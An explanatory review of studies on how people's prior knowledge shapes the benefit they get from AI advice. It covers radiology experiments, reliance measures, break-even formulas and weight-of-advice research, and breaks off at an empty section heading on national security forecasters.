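# Prior knowledge and who benefits from AI advice

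## Novices, experts and how AI advice is tested

AI advice is a recommendation, estimate or diagnosis that an AI system gives to a person who then makes the decision. Radiologists use it when they read scans, and researchers have also studied it in tasks such as spotting faked videos and predicting rearrests. What a person gets out of the advice depends partly on their domain knowledge, which is what they already know about the subject, not about AI. Novices have little domain knowledge and experts have a lot, but researchers draw the line between them differently from study to study.

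A small experiment in Munich illustrates the difference. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on twenty scans of the brain's blood vessels. Commercial AI software had marked the spots it classed as aneurysms. On ten of the scans, at least one mark was wrong and pointed to something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel. Three readers were residents, doctors still training in radiology, with a year or less of experience in neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each read all twenty scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the marks and once without.

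Without the software, residents and neuroradiologists did equally well on spots that it had falsely marked as aneurysms. Each group rated these spots as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With the marks on the screen, the residents gave that rating in only 7 of 30 readings, while the neuroradiologists again gave it in 19. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. But the software helped the residents much more than the neuroradiologists in finding real aneurysms. The residents found 69% on their own and all of them with the software, while the neuroradiologists went from 94% to 97%. Each group had only three readers, and the researchers deliberately chose cases with far more false marks than a clinic would see, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effects.

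Much of the research on prior knowledge and AI advice centers on three claims: novices gain most when the AI is right, novices lose most when it is wrong, and experts discount correct advice. Discounting advice means giving it less weight than one's own opinion, which is a mistake only if the advice deserved more. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on finding collapsed lungs, makes both claims about novices, stating that for junior doctors "a correct alert helps most, but an incorrect one can harm most". On experts, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* suggests that qualified radiographers' lower trust in AI may anchor them to their first decision, though this explanation is conjecture.

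The Munich experiment provides evidence on both claims about novices but hardly any on whether experts discount correct advice. Three neuroradiologists each looked for twelve aneurysms, which gave them 36 chances to miss one. They detected 94%, so they missed about two, and advice had almost nothing to correct. Researchers need cases that experts get wrong to find out whether experts reject good advice.

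### The judge-advisor design

Psychologists worked out how to measure a person's response to advice well before anyone asked the question about AI. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced what is now the standard set-up. One person, the judge, answers a question, for instance how far apart two cities are. The judge then sees an advisor's answer and gives a final answer, which may or may not differ from the first. With both answers on record, a researcher can see whether the judge moved towards the advice and, for numerical questions, how far. (The share of the distance covered is the weight of advice.)

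Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 studies and described the typical laboratory experiment. The judges are university students or other laypeople, the advisor is anonymous, and the judges receive advice whether or not they want it. The experiment takes minutes. Much of the classic evidence therefore concerns people with no special knowledge of the subject, so it should be applied to experts with some care.

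The method for studying human advice needed little change to study AI advice. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) had participants set a slider between two possible answers, such as two periods of painting. Participants then saw advice labelled as coming from either an AI or other people, and could move the slider again. The advice was identical under both labels. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) records more at each step. Participants read a profile of a person, predict one of two outcomes and rate their confidence from one to seven. They then read the AI's prediction with a written explanation, identify the features it highlighted as an attention check, and predict and rate their confidence again.

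When a question has only two possible answers, the advice often agrees with the participant's first answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) shows advice only when it contradicts the first answer, because agreeing advice never changed a decision in a pre-study with ten students. This is efficient, but participants learn that any advice means disagreement, and the researchers cannot see whether agreement from an AI makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

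### Advice after a first answer or from the start

AI experiments use both the judge-advisor order, in which participants give a first answer before seeing the advice, and a simpler order, in which they see the advice from the start. The names vary by field. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls them the human-first and AI-first workflows, while Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, call them the "independent-then-revise" and "dependent" sequences.

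Showing advice after a first answer gives the more detailed measurement, because the researcher knows for each case whether the person was right to begin with, whether the AI was right, and what the person did about any disagreement. The researcher can then calculate the correction rate, which is how often a person who was wrong adopts correct advice, and the misleading rate, which is how often a person who was right abandons the answer for wrong advice. This design is somewhat less realistic, because at work people often see the AI's output before they have formed an opinion. Committing to an answer first may also change what a person does with the advice.

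Showing advice from the start is closer to many real workflows, but if a doctor's diagnosis matches the AI's, researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether the doctor took the advice or would have reached the same diagnosis without it. They address this by collecting unaided answers separately, from the same people on another occasion or from a comparable group. The Munich experiment used the same people, who looked at the AI marks before the original images in one reading and read the same case unaided weeks earlier or later. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because doctors do not always agree with themselves a month later. The neuroradiologists' result also stayed at 19 of 30, but some of their ratings could have gone up while others went down.

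A study cannot show that advice did harm unless it also collects unaided answers. If Kim and colleagues had collected only the readings with AI, they would have seen 7 confident all-clears out of 30 from the residents and 19 from the neuroradiologists, and the obvious explanation would have been that residents are worse at telling a vessel loop from an aneurysm. But both groups gave 19 confident all-clears without AI, which shows that the gap came from the AI's false marks. The problem is worse when the AI tends to fail on hard cases, because people would get many of those wrong anyway. Low accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong is then due partly to the difficulty of the cases and partly to the advice, in unknown proportions.

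Sánchez (2026) argues in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, for measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI assistance. Sánchez applies the same reasoning to a trial in which all 44 physicians had completed a course in AI literacy. The trial could not estimate the course's effect because it had no untrained group for comparison.

### Following and rejecting advice

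When a person and an AI disagree, the outcome depends on whether the AI is right and on whether the person follows it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct answer, thanks to the advice | Under-reliance: the person keeps a wrong answer |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance: the person adopts a wrong answer | The person avoids the AI's error |

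Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. If a question has only two possible answers, a person who rejects wrong advice will always be correct, but if it has more than two, they can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

The rows need separate scores. Imagine 100 disagreements in which the AI is right 80 times. Someone who follows every piece of advice gets all 80 top-row cases right and all 20 bottom-row cases wrong. Someone who rejects everything gets the reverse. Neither has shown any ability to judge the advice, yet each gets a perfect score on one row. Net gain depends on how often each row comes up. An experiment in which the AI is always right contains only the top row, so blind acceptance would look like the ideal strategy. *From Evidence to Decision* mentions an experiment with this limitation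 from the literature on cognitive forcing, which covers techniques that make people think before they see or accept an AI's answer.

What the follower and the rejecter both lack is discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measure it with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let *H* be the share of correct advice that a person follows and *F* the share of wrong advice, counting only disagreements. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

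- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A negative *c* means that a person generally tends to accept advice, and a positive *c* means that they tend to reject it. A person who follows 90% of correct advice and 90% of wrong advice has a *d′* of zero and a *c* of about −1.3. If the same person followed only 30% of the wrong advice, *d′* would rise to about 1.8. The difference between *d′* and *c* matters when comparing novices with experts, because one group may follow more wrong advice either because it is worse at telling correct advice from wrong or because it is more willing to follow advice in general.

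However, labelling each case in hindsight can class sensible decisions as over-reliance. Suppose an AI is right in nine out of ten disagreements and the person can't recognise the tenth. Following the AI every time is sensible, but it counts as over-reliance in the table whenever the AI is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, regard this as a flaw in the usual definition. They point out that it can produce contradictions. A person with AI support may do worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, even though most of the errors in the same experiment come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much.

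Their alternative starts from the reliance level, the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer when the two disagree. A person over-relies when this level is higher than that of a rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies when it is lower. By this definition, the person in the example who always follows the AI does not over-rely.

Guo and colleagues also divide the points that people lose into two kinds. In an invented example, the best possible use of the human and AI answers would score 90, and a participant scores 82. Someone who accepted advice as often as the participant could score 87 at best. Three of the lost points are a reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The other five are a discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The researchers express both losses as a fraction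 of what ideal use would add to the better of human and AI alone. Most experiments still report over-reliance case by case, which is easier to observe, but a high count doesn't necessarily mean that people were foolish to follow the advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, though researchers often use the term loosely for any acceptance of wrong advice. Sánchez traces the idea to research on aviation, and *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on conversational AI advisors, likewise defines it by the lack of adequate scrutiny. Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance, but either can occur without the other. A person can check wrong advice carefully and still find it convincing, or accept correct advice without checking and come to no harm.

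The Munich ratings do not show which of these happened to the residents. With the software, the residents' average reading time fell from 228 seconds to 164. But the neuroradiologists also sped up, from 154 seconds to 118, with no fall in their confident all-clears, so shorter reading times alone are weak evidence that anyone stopped checking.

### Who counts as an expert

Studies define expertise by test scores, unaided performance, profession or years of experience, and the choice affects what a comparison can tell us.

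A test of subject knowledge, such as a financial literacy quiz, comes closest to measuring domain knowledge if the questions match the task. Some researchers ask people to rate themselves instead. *Annie, Are You Okay?* uses self-reported investment expertise in an exploratory analysis. Self-ratings are easy to collect, but they reflect confidence as well as knowledge, and confidence may separately affect how people take advice.

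Unaided accuracy measures how well a person does the task itself. Berger and colleagues sort the people in each of five datasets into three equal groups by their accuracy without AI. This identifies professionals who perform poorly and amateurs who perform well. But some people land in the bottom group partly through bad luck, and their scores would tend to rise on a second attempt even without advice. Researchers can avoid mistaking this rise for a benefit of AI by sorting people on one set of cases and testing the advice on another.

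Profession is easier to establish than prior knowledge. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested dermatologists as well as laypeople, and *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares radiography students with qualified radiographers. But professionals differ from novices in more than knowledge. Two of the Munich radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, a concern that a student answering the same question in an experiment doesn't have.

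Years of experience are the simplest measure to collect but a rather indirect one, since time in a job may not bring skill at the particular task. One of the colonoscopy datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalyse counts doctors as experts if they have performed the procedure for at least five years. Who ranks as more experienced can also depend on whether one counts all years in radiology or only those in neuroradiology, which are closer to the task of reading brain scans. Among the board-certified radiologists in Munich, one had 6.5 years in radiology and 2.5 in neuroradiology, while another had 5 and 3. Among the neuroradiologists, one had 9 and 4, while another had 8 and 6.

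Ranking the groups by unaided performance would also change their order, and the new order would depend on the measure. Without AI, the board-certified radiologists found 97% of the aneurysms, slightly more than the neuroradiologists, and the residents found the smallest share. But the board-certified radiologists' specificity, a measure of how well readers avoid false alarms, was only 70%, below the residents' 81% and the neuroradiologists' 88%. With so few readers, these gaps may be due to chance.

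## How the gains and losses add up

AI advice improves a person's accuracy if it corrects more answers than it spoils. For yes-or-no questions, the balance depends on the person's unaided accuracy *p*, the AI's accuracy *a*, the correction rate *c* and the misleading rate *m*. (This *c* is unrelated to the *c* for response bias in signal detection theory.)

Suppose that the AI's errors are independent of the person's. The person is wrong and the AI right in a share *a*(1 − *p*) of all cases, and the person switches to the correct answer in a fraction *c* of these. The person is right and the AI wrong in a share (1 − *a*)*p*, and the person gives up the right answer in a fraction *m* of these. Subtracting losses from gains gives

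net change in accuracy = *a*(1 − *p*)*c* − (1 − *a*)*pm*

The formula leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agree, because it assumes that people keep their answer when the AI gives the same one. On a yes-or-no question, this covers every case in which both are right or both are wrong. The formula also assumes that *c* and *m* are the same for easy and hard cases and for strong and weak AIs, and that people put as much effort into their own answers as they would without an AI.

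Studies that score reliance only when the person and the AI disagree, such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), cannot test what happens when they agree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives fuller counts for seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw AI advice and then made a final decision. In six of the studies, clinicians abandoned between 0% and 2.6% of the correct diagnoses that the AI confirmed. In the seventh, seven orthopedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays abandoned 9% (16 of 177).

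Riedl and Weidmann (2026) give a much higher estimate in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analyzed the answers of 667 people who worked on math, physics and moral reasoning questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. With GPT-4o, the stronger of two models, they estimate that 8.6% of answers went from right to wrong, and that the AI was right in most of these cases (5.6% of all answers). But they used a statistical model to simulate each person's answers with and without AI, so some of the switches may be chance differences between two simulated answers.

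Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who conversed with an AI improved even on questions that it could not solve alone, a gain that the formula rules out. They applied the same approach to older data on one-way advice, from 1,621 people, and found that people with advice did worse than people without it on every question that the AI got wrong. So the formula suits one-way advice better than a long exchange with a chatbot.

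### An invented example

The figures below describe an imaginary novice and an imaginary expert. The novice accepts most advice, right or wrong. The expert accepts less of both kinds and is much better at rejecting wrong advice.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy *p* | 50% | 85% |
| Correction rate *c* | 80% | 50% |
| Misleading rate *m* | 70% | 20% |
| **AI right in 80% of cases** | | |
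| Answers corrected, per 100 cases | 32 | 6 |
| Answers spoiled, per 100 cases | 7 | 3.4 |
| Net change | +25 points | +2.6 points |
| **AI right in 40% of cases** | | |
| Answers corrected, per 100 cases | 16 | 3 |
| Answers spoiled, per 100 cases | 21 | 10.2 |
| Net change | −5 points | −7.2 points |

With the better AI, the novice gains almost ten times as much as the expert. With the worse AI both lose, and the expert loses slightly more. (An AI that is right on 40% of yes-or-no questions is worse than a coin toss, but a generally good AI might do this badly on an unfamiliar kind of case.)

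The expert has the larger net loss because the expert gains too few corrections to make up for the right answers lost. The expert starts with only 15 wrong answers in 100, the AI is right on 6 of those, and the expert accepts the correction on 3. The novice recovers 16. The expert loses only about 10 right answers while the novice loses 21, even though the expert starts with 85 and the novice with 50, because the expert rejects most of the wrong advice.

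When the AI is wrong, the novice still loses far more than the expert, 35 points compared with 17. A researcher who reported only those cases would correctly conclude that wrong advice harms novices most, while one who reported total accuracy with the 40% AI would correctly conclude that experts fare worse.

Riedl and Weidmann found that opportunity can matter a great deal even when people of different ability respond to the AI in the same way. They split their participants into three equal groups by ability. With GPT-4o, the least able group went from wrong to right on an estimated 41% of questions and from right to wrong on 6%. For the most able group, the figures were 24% and 10%. But both groups corrected about 70% of the answers they would have got wrong alone, and lost about 15% of those they would have got right. The most able group gained less and lost more because its members would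 have got more questions right alone. These rates are not quite *c* and *m*, since they pool cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong. Also, the most able third of an online sample are not necessarily experts.

### Break-even accuracy

The break-even accuracy is the AI accuracy at which a given person's gains and losses cancel out. Setting the net change to zero gives

*a*/(1 − *a*) = *pm*/((1 − *p*)*c*)

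For the invented novice, the right-hand side is 0.35/0.40, so the break-even accuracy is about 47%. For the expert, it is 0.17/0.075, which gives a break-even accuracy of about 69%. An AI that is right 60% of the time would therefore help the novice and harm the expert.

The right-hand side is also the person's own odds of being right, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *m*/*c*. If someone follows wrong advice as readily as correct advice, *m*/*c* is 1, and the AI has to be at least as accurate as the person to be useful. The better someone discriminates between correct and wrong advice, the less accurate the AI needs to be. The expert is right 85% of the time but can benefit from an AI that is right only 70% of the time, because the expert follows wrong advice less than half as often as correct advice. The novice barely discriminates, so the AI's break-even accuracy is just under the novice's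 own accuracy of 50%.

The net change itself splits in a similar way:

net change = *m*(*a* − *p*) + (*c* − *m*)*a*(1 − *p*)

Here *m*(*a* − *p*) is what the person would gain by following correct and incorrect advice alike at the rate *m*. The rest comes from discrimination, which means following correct advice more often than that. With the 80% AI, 21 of the novice's 25 points come from the AI being more accurate than the novice, and 4 come from discrimination. The expert would lose 1 point by following advice indiscriminately, because the AI is less accurate than the expert, but gains 3.6 through discrimination.

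How often a person follows the AI is a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case, in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time. The person's accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong advice, but 33% if they reject only correct advice.

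### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

The formula's least realistic assumption is probably that the person and the AI make errors independently, because a blurred scan is hard for doctors and software alike. To drop that assumption, let *u* be the share of cases in which only the AI is right and *v* the share in which only the person is right. The net change is then *uc* − *vm*.

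The difference *u* − *v* always equals *a* − *p*, however much the errors overlap. If *a* and *p* stay the same but the person and the AI are both wrong in an extra share *d* of cases, *u* and *v* both shrink by *d*. The person loses that many chances to be corrected and avoids the same number of chances to be misled, so the net change falls by *d*(*c* − *m*). More overlap therefore reduces the benefit for a person who can tell right advice from wrong (*c* > *m*), but makes no difference to a person who cannot (*c* = *m*).

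In the invented example, they matter much more to the expert. If the 80% AI is wrong in every case that the expert gets wrong, it has nothing to correct, and the expert's gain of 2.6 points becomes a loss of 1 point. If the two never err on the same case, the gain rises to 3.5 points. The novice gains between 24 and 26 points whatever the overlap. (This holds *c* and *m* constant, although people may well respond differently to advice on hard cases.)

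In all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, the clinicians and the AI were wrong on the same cases more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. The excess was small in two studies, but in the other five, joint errors were 1.5 to 2.4 times as frequent as expected. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI advice, so the overlap in those studies partly reflects the errors that the researchers chose to plant.

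In one of the two studies with a real AI, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 video clips of the colon and rectum. They and the AI were both wrong in 13% of readings, about twice the share expected if their errors were independent. With the study's own accuracies and response rates, the independent-errors formula gives a gain of 5.4 points, but the actual disagreements produced only 2.7. The endoscopists' total gain was 3.4 points, because they corrected diagnoses that both they and the AI had got wrong more often than they abandoned right ones that the AI had confirmed.

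Language models also tend to make errors on the same questions as people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which uses test items on subjects such as deceptive AI and bias, committees of people scored 62.5% and a Sonnet model scored 65.3%. The people were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, compared with about 22% if their errors had been independent. Errors were more strongly correlated between two AI models, Sonnet and a Gemini model (0.60), than between people and a model (0.41). *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that human and model errors were correlated, strongly in forecasting and more weakly in predictions about social-science studies. Prompting the models to anticipate human errors, argue against the obvious answer or use different information did not reliably remove the overlap.

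When a job has several parts, an AI can help experts more than novices if it is strong where experts are weak. *Do Prediction Technologies Help Novices or Experts More?*, an essay on innovation research, explains this with a simple model. An AI that solves the same sub-problems as an expert mainly helps novices catch up. If it instead solves sub-problems that experts find hard, experts can combine its output with what they already do well, while novices remain stuck on the rest. The essay's example is gold mining after 1972, when cheap satellite images became available. Established firms found more gold in all the mapped areas. Newer firms did so only where regulation and other institutional barriers were low or moderate, because the maps did not help them obtain permits. Developers can also deliberately give an advisor such strengths by tuning it to one user's mistakes.

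### Doing better than the AI alone

A person can gain a lot from advice and still do worse than the AI would have done alone. The invented novice goes from 50% to 75% correct with advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time. The expert reaches 87.6%, which is better than either the expert or the AI does alone.

To beat the AI, a person has to overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. In 100 cases, the novice overrules the 80%-accurate AI rightly 3 times and wrongly 8 times, while the expert overrules it rightly 13.6 times and wrongly 6 times. Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. When the person always keeps an answer that both share, the pair is more accurate than either partner alone if and only if the person was right in most of the disagreements settled in the person's favor, and the AI was right in most of those settled in the AI's favor.

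*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is the best-known evidence on how often pairs manage this. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on generative AI. Differences are given as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

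The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though still a good deal better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with a study that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. The AI scored 73% on both fake hotel reviews and bird photographs. With its advice, people's scores rose from 55% to 69% on the reviews and from 81% to 90% on the photographs.

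But a reversal like this can occur even if people judge advice equally well on both tasks. Suppose that they accept 50% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice on each task, and that errors are independent. The formula then gives 68.5% for the hotel reviews, which is below the AI, and 83.6% for the birds, which is above both partners. Mostly keeping their own answers hurts people much more when the AI is the stronger partner. The actual 90% on birds requires better judgment than this, because people would have to accept at least 65% of correct advice even if wrong advice never misled them.

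The seven clinical studies fit the same pattern. Clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone in the three studies where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone in the four where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this shortfall a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest a different explanation, since the clinicians in those four studies overruled the AI too readily. In the study of potential gastrointestinal bleeding, they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 649 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 75 times.

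Newer AI has not changed the average result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and analyze experiments on generative AI, and its October 2026 update covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allow the second comparison, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Humans also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

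These averages depend on how researchers design their experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Compared with the better partner working alone, human–AI teams appeared to do better with this feedback (*g* = 0.12) than without it (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

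The choice of cases can matter just as much. Riedl and Weidmann used a dataset called ChatBench and found that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, which scored 71%. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, used part of the same dataset, keeping only the cases in which the AI gave a definite answer. They found the opposite, with GPT-4o alone scoring 88.4% and people using it scoring 85.1%.

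### How a better AI can lead to worse decisions

With *c* and *m* fixed, a more accurate AI always improves the outcome, as long as the person sometimes follows it. But people may change how they use an AI as it improves. In *Working with AI*, Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024) prove that a tiny increase in the AI's accuracy can then cause a sudden drop in the accuracy of the final decision, even if the person is perfectly rational.

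The result holds only if the person cares about more than being right. Whatever their own answer, they would rather the AI be wrong, either to share the blame for a mistake or to take sole credit for a success. Suppose a doctor reads scans, 60% of which are clear, and is right 80% of the time without the AI. Agreeing with a correct AI is worth twice as much to the doctor as disagreeing with a wrong one, perhaps because being the only one who is wrong has such bad consequences.

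When the AI is right slightly less than 75% of the time, the doctor's best strategy is to report an abnormality only if both the doctor and the AI see one. The final decision is then right about 81% of the time. Once the AI's accuracy passes 75%, the risk of being the only one who is wrong outweighs everything else, and the doctor does best by copying the AI. Both *c* and *m* jump to 1, and accuracy falls from 81% to 75%, below what the doctor could have achieved without the AI.

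Accuracy can drop in a similar way when a person becomes more skilled. If a doctor is rewarded more for disagreeing with the AI than for agreeing with it, the doctor may start to ignore an AI that is 80% accurate once their own accuracy rises past 75%. The accuracy of the doctor's decisions then again falls from 81% to 75%. Neither drop occurs if the rewards for agreeing and disagreeing are balanced. The legal worries of the two Munich radiologists suggest that unbalanced rewards are plausible.

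Kong and colleagues describe another way a more capable AI could do harm. A person and an AI often draw on some of the same evidence, and if the person treats the AI's answer as entirely new information, they count the shared evidence twice. In the group's mathematical model, a person who gives the AI full weight and ignores the overlap can do worse than they would alone if they already have more than half of the AI's evidence. When the overlap is this large, making a weak AI somewhat more capable can make the person do worse before it makes them do better.

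The possible damage looks modest. If a person is right 76% of the time alone and already has 90% of the AI's evidence, the model's equations put their lowest accuracy with AI at about 75%, when the AI is right about 65% of the time. In the ChatBench data, Kong and colleagues estimate an overlap of only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model. Participants gave the AI's information little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved, and at that weight the overlap would have to exceed 86% for a weak AI to do any harm. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI. The data also rule out the extreme case in which people ignore the overlap completely.

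The stronger model also did not make people in this dataset easier to mislead. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that a wrong answer from the AI turned a person's right answer into a wrong one in 10.0% of cases with GPT-4o and 12.9% with Llama. This is some evidence against the worry that people stop thinking for themselves as AI improves. But it hardly tests Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model, because participants in an online quiz have little reason to fear being wrong alone.

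## How much weight knowledgeable people give to advice

The invented expert in the last section accepted less advice than the novice, whether it was right or wrong. In most of the experiments below, people who know more also give advice less weight. It is harder to establish whether they give it too little, because they have good reason to rely on their own judgment.

Numerical questions allow the finest measurement, since a person can move part of the way towards a number. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that they cover:

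weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, a weight of 1 means they adopted it, and a weight of 0.5 means they took the average of the two estimates.

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives the example of a person who is asked what year the Suez Canal opened. The person first answers 1905, then learns that an advisor said 1830. Giving the advice a weight of 0.20 would change the answer to 1890, and a weight of 0.33 would change it to 1880. The canal opened in 1869, so these answers are off by 21 and 11 years, compared with 36 for the first guess. The advice was off by 39 years, slightly more than the guess, but it helps because it errs in the opposite direction. The ideal weight in this case would be 0.48, though nobody could work that out without knowing the answer.

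### The best weight on average

Someone who does not know the answer can still choose a weight that works well over many questions. Suppose that neither the person nor the advisor tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Let *X* be the variance of the person's errors, which here is their average squared error, and let *Y* be the variance of the advisor's errors. With a weight of *w*, the variance of the final estimate's errors is

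(1 − *w*)²*X* + *w*²*Y*

This is smallest when

*w* = *X*/(*X* + *Y*)

The best weight to give advice is 0.5 when the person and the advisor are equally accurate. It falls to a third when the person's error variance is half the advisor's, and rises to two-thirds when the person's variance is twice the advisor's. A knowledgeable person should therefore discount the same advice more than a novice should. If the person and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes, a person who is more accurate than the advisor should discount the advice even more than these weights imply.

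A person can miss the best weight by quite a lot and still get most of the benefit of advice. If the person's own estimate and the advice are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, but a weight of 0.25 still achieves three-quarters of the possible reduction in squared error.

People usually give advice less than half the weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Even 0.48 is too low if the advisor is better than the person. The true averages may be lower, because the analysis found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature. Bailey and colleagues did not analyze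 the expertise of the person receiving the advice, so the evidence on knowledge comes from individual experiments.

### Students guessing dates

In Yaniv's first study, 30 students guessed the years of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again with their own answer and another student's estimate, which a computer drew at random from a pool of 50. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. Yaniv split them into two equal groups by the accuracy of their first answers, so "high knowledge" here means only the more accurate half of a group of undergraduates.

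The high-knowledge group gave the advice an average weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 in the low-knowledge group. Errors fell by 15% in the high-knowledge group and 21% in the low-knowledge group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Both groups probably gave the advice too little weight. The first answers of the high-knowledge group were 46 years out on average, those of the low-knowledge group 66 years and the advisors' about 50. If the errors follow distributions of similar shape, the formula gives best weights of roughly 0.47 for the high-knowledge group and 0.64 for the low-knowledge group. Each group gave the advice about half of what it deserved. The better-informed students were right to discount it more than the others, but they were not the only ones who discounted it too much. (These best weights are probably too far apart, because some students will have landed in the low-knowledge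 group through a few unlucky guesses.)

Yaniv directly estimated the best weight for advice from the correct answers, and it averaged 0.44. The students' actual weights averaged 0.27. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced their remaining errors only slightly, by about one year in the high-knowledge group and less than three years in the low-knowledge group.

The second study, with 48 students and 24 questions, varied how far the advice was from the student's first answer. The computer again used real answers from earlier participants, choosing ones that averaged 24, 50 or 94 years away. In the third study, with 76 students, Yaniv created the advice by adding years to the student's own answer or subtracting them. Near advice was 15 to 20 years away, intermediate advice 40 to 45 and far advice 70 to 75.

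| Average weight of advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 2: real answers** | | | |
| High knowledge | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Low knowledge | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| **Study 3: constructed answers** | | | |
| High knowledge | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Low knowledge | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In the second study, the high-knowledge group gave distant advice about half the weight it gave near advice. The low-knowledge group did not discount distant advice at all. Errors fell by 6% in the high-knowledge group and 27% in the low-knowledge group, and this time the difference was statistically significant. But the high-knowledge students had much less to gain, since their first answers were off by an average of 35 years, compared with 64 for the others.

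It can make sense to distrust distant advice. The formula for the best weight leaves out distance, but it assumes that the person knows how reliable the advisor is. These students knew only that the advisor had taken part in a similar study. A gap of 90 years suggests that somebody has made a bad mistake, and a student who is usually close to the truth can reasonably suspect the advisor. Yaniv offers much the same explanation. But when a knowledgeable person makes a bad mistake, good advice will be far from their answer, so they will give it little weight when they need it most.

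The third study tested whether students could tell good advice from bad. Half of the advice pointed towards the correct year and half pointed away from it. Averaged over the three distances, the high-knowledge group gave a weight of 0.31 to advice that pointed the right way and 0.23 to advice that pointed the wrong way. The low-knowledge group gave weights of 0.37 and 0.32. Both groups therefore showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, and they did not differ significantly in this ability. They clearly differed only for far advice. The high-knowledge group gave far advice more weight when it pointed the right way (0.27 against 0.18), while the low-knowledge group gave it slightly more when it pointed the wrong way (0.34 against 0.29).

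Average errors barely changed, falling from 66 years to 63. Since the advice was equally likely to point in either direction, it gave students no new information. Those who couldn't tell which direction was right would have done best to ignore it. Giving advice little weight, a small mistake in the first study, was therefore an advantage in the third, although the students had no way of knowing this.

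### Forecasts by national security professionals

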